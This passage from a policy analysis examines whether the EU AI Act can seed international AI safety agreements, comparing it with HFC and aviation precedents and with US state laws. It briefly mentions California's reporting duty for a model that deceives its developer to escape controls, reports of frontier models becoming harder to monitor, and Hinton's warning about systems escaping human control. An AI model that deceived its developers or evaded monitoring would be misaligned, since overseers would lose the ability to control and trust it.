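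| Reduce risks by filtering requests on a server | Filter everywhere, or only for users in the EU | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Protect the parameters against theft | Secure every place that stores them | The same protection |
| Report serious incidents | Write to the AI Office | Nothing, unless somebody passes the report on |

A foreign government would find a clause on sharing incident warnings more attractive than one on risk assessment, although risk assessment sounds more important. Incident reports stay in Brussels by default, so a partner would gain most from a promise to share them. A promise on risk assessment would add least, because that duty spreads beyond the EU anyway.

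It is hard to prove that EU law causes the good behaviour other countries benefit from. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before the Act was final and long before its duties applied. Both companies would probably test their models without the Act. The law matters more for developers that want to stop testing or never started.

### Models that came late or not at all

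Companies have more often delayed products in Europe than changed them. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority asked questions. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU until the spring of 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

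In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models (which process images as well as text) in the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. The April 2025 licence for Llama 4 still barred EU-based companies and individuals from using the multimodal models directly, though they could use products that others had built on them.

These cases are only partial evidence about the AI Act. They all began before the duties for general-purpose models applied, and data protection and competition law explain several of them. But they show how developers respond when they dislike a European rule or doubt what it requires. As far as is publicly known, none of the companies built a safer model for Europe. Europeans got the same product later or went without, while people elsewhere used it. If the AI Office's demands led to a similar delay, people in other countries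 would be the first to discover a new model's faults.

### When the supplier's government closes the market

Bradford's theory is about a government that decides what may enter its market, but the United States showed in June 2026 that a government can also restrict what leaves. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Anthropic said it would have had to check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for all customers.

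Bradford's fifth condition favored Washington here because the company could not easily separate its customers, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. At the G7 summit that week, von der Leyen stressed that Europeans and Americans use "each other's trusted technology" and share an interest in safe access to the best models. Europe did not lose the models permanently, since the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 by September.

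The episode weakens the EU's position in two ways. The Commission's strongest sanction is to take a model off the European market, and the threat works best when the developer wants to sell in Europe more than Europeans want the model. A hospital that relies on a frontier model to find security flaws in its software would suffer from a recall too. The US government could also forbid a developer to cooperate. The Commission can demand a model's parameters and source code, but if the US government ordered the company not to give foreigners access to them, the company would have to violate either that order or the EU's rules.

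But the shutdown also gives other governments a reason to want an agreement. Canada, Japan and Brazil could lose access to a model overnight, as the EU did, and a joint arrangement on access would be worth more to them than a promise about tests that Anthropic performs anyway. The EU cannot provide that arrangement by itself, because the government of the country where the developers work decides who has access.

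### Two agreements from October 2016

EU law has preceded global agreements before, with very different results. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The EU passed a law to phase them down in 2014, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down worldwide through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Also in 2016, governments agreed on a scheme for emissions from international flights, four years after the EU had tried to charge for them.

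| | Fluorinated gases | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule | Regulation of April 2014, applied from January 2015 | Directive of 2008, applied from January 2012 |
| What it required | HFC sales, measured by their warming effect, fall to 21% of the 2009–2012 average by 2030 | Airlines surrender allowances for all emissions of flights to and from EU airports |
| American response | Had proposed a global phase-down itself | Law of November 2012 allowing the government to forbid compliance |
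| What the EU did next | Kept the rule and tightened it in 2024 | Limited the charge essentially to flights within Europe |
| Global agreement | Kigali Amendment, 15 October 2016 | Offsetting scheme, 6 October 2016 |
| What it requires | Most rich countries cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, most developing countries by 80% by 2045 | Airlines offset emissions above a baseline, voluntarily for states until 2027 |

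The history of the Kigali Amendment nearly fits the four-step argument. The EU already had a rule limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and enforced it through quotas. It could accept the treaty's first cuts with little extra effort because its own law required about the same cuts until the early 2030s. The amendment entered into force in January 2019.

The treaty should not be credited to the EU's law, though. Island states and the North American governments had proposed a global phase-down from 2009 onwards, and Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work on one in June 2013, ten months before the EU adopted its regulation. The EU's law probably helped by showing that a steep phase-down was practical, but the support of the largest economies made agreement possible. The US Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with some Republicans in favour.

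The aviation charge was cheap by comparison. The Commission expected it to add only a few euros to most tickets. The Court of Justice upheld it in December 2011, but foreign governments objected because the EU was charging for emissions outside its airspace. The American airlines that brought the case calculated that only about 9% of the emissions of a flight from San Francisco to London occurred over the EU. China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up orders for its aircraft. On 12 November 2012, 15 days before Obama signed the American law, the prospect of retaliation was enough to make the Commission propose suspending the charge for long-haul flights.

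### Which precedent AI resembles

The two cases differed in several respects, and AI does not fall on the same side in all of them.

The gas quotas applied to products sold in the EU, while the aviation charge also applied to the parts of flights outside it, over California and the Atlantic. The AI Act mostly covers products, as the gas quotas did. It would be more like the aviation charge if the Commission adopted Pistillo's reading and supervised models that companies use only internally. The closer the AI Office comes to directing what happens inside American laboratories, the more likely it is to meet the kind of response the aviation charge met in 2012.

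**Who gains abroad.** American chemical companies held patents on substitutes for HFCs and stood to sell more of them under a treaty limiting HFCs, while airlines had nothing comparable to sell. Frontier AI developers are somewhere in between. None of them sells a harmless model that can do everything a dangerous one can, but a developer that already pays for careful tests gains if its competitors have to pay for them too. Most of the best-known American developers have signed at least the code's safety chapter.

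Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay into a fund that covers developing countries' costs, and members will stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033. The aviation scheme has neither a fund nor trade restrictions. Existing proposals for AI include giving poorer countries access to expertise and evaluations, which would cost much less than a fund but may persuade fewer governments.

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is the way customs officers can weigh a cylinder of gas. The best available measure, the amount of computation used in training, leaves out much of what makes models capable.

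**What Washington wants.** The United States supported limits on HFCs and opposed the aviation charge. In 2026 it opposed international AI rules.

The AI Act's legal design resembles that of the gas regulation, but its politics are closer to those of the aviation dispute. One large difference is that no American law like the 2012 aviation law has targeted the AI Act, although the American government has attacked the EU's digital fines and threatened tariffs over them. The Commission has so far given the United States little reason to pass such a law. If the EU wants an international agreement like Kigali, it should probably avoid claiming authority over models used only internally abroad and concentrate on showing that its rules are practical. Other governments can copy those rules without conceding that Brussels may regulate them.

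### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

At a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina in early September 2026, the Trump administration launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. The article also reports an argument by Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, that Europe and America keep arriving at similar protections, Europe by regulating in advance and America through courts and state law. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) likewise reports that the dispute has shifted to which guardrails advanced AI needs and how governments should introduce them.

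*Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier turn in American policy from safety to "America First". The Obama White House stressed safety, fairness and accountability in 2016, while Trump's executive order of February 2019 put competitiveness and technical leadership first. A partner should not treat the 2026 position as permanent, or expect it to reverse before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

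On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, whereas the EU can fine the same companies, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). An external auditor who looks at internal controls may never test whether a model can help someone misuse a pathogen. Still, companies that voluntarily accept an external auditor under the accord will find it harder to argue to the EU that outside scrutiny is unworkable.

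Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing calls the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, and the next exchange was due by November. So the administration that rejects international regulation accepted an arrangement on incidents with its main rival. It objects to rules that bind American companies, but governments could agree to warn each other quickly without such rules. This is the best evidence that part of the EU's careful clause could interest Washington, though as a political commitment and without the duty on developers.

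The dialogue should also concern the EU, which isn't a party to it. The two governments with the most frontier developers can exchange warnings without consulting the EU about the AI Act's requirements.

China objects less to regulation in principle. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Trust would be harder to establish, because Chinese checks deal largely with political content, and a foreign government would want to know whether anyone had tested the same model for cyber-attack risks. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers also have not signed the EU's code of practice.

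### The EU's campaign

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen endorsed some AI executives' call to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of models that help build their successors. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support this, and to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she gave no date for the laboratory meeting. She also proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that covers AI and cybersecurity.

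Cooperation on evaluation and early warning fits what the EU can already offer, but slowing development doesn't, because the AI Act gives the Commission no power over the pace of training. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute praised von der Leyen's directness but said her speech lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody can show to be under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was deregulating with the technology industry. His criticism fits the delay of the high-risk rules better than the duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Omnibus didn't change.

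At a conference in Brussels at the end of September, Virkkunen acknowledged that the United States had publicly rejected international regulation because it feared harm to innovation. She said the EU would keep seeking agreements on AI safety and security while enforcing its own rules, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. This approach makes sense because enforcement doesn't weaken the EU's negotiating position and may strengthen it. If the EU had made its rules conditional on the United States signing an agreement, it would have neither the rules nor the agreement.

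The EU's 27 leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, warned them about systems that escape human control. He urged Europe to initiate global governance, according to von der Leyen's account in LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, argued afterwards that the EU's experience with the AI Act lets it help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

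Not every leader shared the urgency. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were much more important things, and the talks soon turned to who should represent the EU in peace negotiations over Ukraine. Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, also quotes a senior European official admitting that the leaders were not experts on AI. They agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, The Brussels Times reports. Much of the meeting dealt with investment, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead the AI race, according to Boursorama. Governments that hope to win that race are less likely to propose limits on how fast AI is developed.

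Three days later, the Financial Times published *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy, the original source for the claim that the EU revived its campaign after the American elections of early November. Uuk (2026) summarises the report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The EU hopes that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies have made a deal more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opening in the new Congress but expected the work to take time. Virkkunen pointed to the G7, G20 and UN and argued that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders.

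EU technology ministers discussed a global AI safety agreement on 1 December. Hungary's minister said that the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays Politico. Hungary had already proposed placing external evaluators inside frontier laboratories. Ministers' support matters because the EU cannot negotiate without the Council, but the report does not mention a mandate, and ministers would still have to agree on a text. France also wants Europe to help shape safety frameworks. Estonia's concerns include autonomous weapons, and covering those would probably require a mixed agreement, which would be slower.

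Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to back it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on common but non-binding standards. A similar body for AI would suit the EU quite well, because the AI Office could exchange information with other authorities without waiting for a treaty. It would be less useful to a government that wants enforceable limits.

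The United States is also recruiting partners, as Euronews reported the day before the Dublin meeting in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). If Washington made access to chips or models conditional on joining such an alliance, some governments would have to weigh membership against whatever the EU offered.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will control the committees from January 2027. Their plans overlap with EU law more than the president's do. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.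 If Congress made independent audits compulsory, US law would include a requirement that the EU's careful clause had to leave out.

The United States is unlikely to agree soon. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, Trump can veto them, and he has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules, as UNN's *Democrats plan to introduce numerous AI bills* reports, citing Reuters. After the election he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The same article suggests that some Republicans might support particular safeguards. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

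The election matters even less for a treaty, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate can approve one only after he submits it, by a two-thirds majority. In *Friendlier Congress, restless president*, the European think tank ECFR expects a Congress that is friendlier to Europeans but has little interest in foreign policy and little power to constrain the president abroad. Trump may even become less accommodating, because foreign policy is where he can still act alone.

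The EU has some reason to start work on a treaty even if the current US administration refuses to take part. The EU might not ratify a treaty before mid-2030, a year and a half after Trump's term ends, so a later administration may decide whether the United States joins.

### Common standards without a federal treaty

Several American states already require some of what the EU requires. National Law Review expects laws in California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas to keep setting the baseline for compliance, because the new Congress is much less likely to override them. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, come closest to Chapter V.

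| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Signatories of the code send it to the AI Office | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days for signatories | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
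| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The biggest American developers fall under all three regimes, so they have a reason to write one framework that satisfies all of them. Once they do, adopting a common format takes regulators little effort. Only the EU rules would cover the model from the earlier examples, which was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

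Rules with similar headings can impose different duties. In the earlier hospital example, signatories of the EU's code have to report both the breach and the patient's death. California would probably require no report, because it counts misuse only when the harm is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But California does require a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its own developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. EU law is weak on near misses of this kind, and the EU could adopt California's rule.

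An EU official would have to compare individual duties before counting any US state as part of a common standard, because a state with an AI law may not have comparable rules for general-purpose models. Illinois's rules on AI in employment decisions, in force since January 2026, overlap with the EU's high-risk rules on hiring but do not address model theft or loss of control.

US states can cooperate with foreign governments within limits. The Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign powers. But California linked its carbon market to Québec's in 2014, and when the first Trump administration sued, a federal court upheld the link in 2020. A shared incident form, or parallel changes to each side's own definitions, would be a much smaller step. Sharing confidential reports would be harder, because the EU would have to accept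 a state's emergency service as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78(5).

The Trump administration could still challenge state AI laws in court. An approach that relies on parallel laws would survive only to the extent that the state laws did, and the EU can't help California defend its statute.

### What the EU has to trade

The EU's best assets in a negotiation are an enforced law, which makes its promise credible, and the information the AI Office collects under it. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The British and Canadian governments would presumably like to see the answers. A country without such a law can offer research, but not answers that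 a company gave under threat of a fine.

The opposing case is that the EU gives up very little itself, because its promises mostly bind foreign companies. *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (Euronews, 2026) reports that sceptics in the European Parliament made a similar point after von der Leyen's speech, noting that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. From Washington, a treaty that requires tests and incident reports looks like a burden on American companies and a few French ones. The EU cannot offer to slow down its own frontier laboratories in return for American restraint, the way the Soviet Union could offer to scrap missiles.

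This objection is strongest against limits on training and weakest against sharing information, because a warning is equally useful whether or not the sender has a frontier developer. The EU also has things to trade outside Chapter V. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a serious agreement on computing power would need European cooperation. And if EU law changed to let the AI Office accept evaluations from a trusted foreign institute, American companies could avoid some duplicate tests. That would be a concession to the US government, which complains about the burden on its industry.

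The objection may also weaken with time. Von der Leyen estimates that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment for technological sovereignty, and Mensch wants Europe to compete at the frontier. If some of that money produced a European model as capable as the American ones, a promise to keep Article 55 would constrain a company the EU had paid to create. The EU would then give up more by keeping the promise, which would make it more valuable to other governments. A government that expects Europe to succeed should therefore want a written commitment before that happens.

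An agreement could still be useful without the United States. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Norway have joined related initiatives or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. If these countries adopted the same duties as the EU, a developer that wanted to avoid those duties would have to give up a much larger market, so delaying or withholding products, as happened in Europe with Bard and Llama, would cost it more. American developers would meet the shared standard to sell in these countries, whether or not their own government signed. Washington could respond as it did to the aviation charge, but it would then be in a dispute with most of its allies at once.
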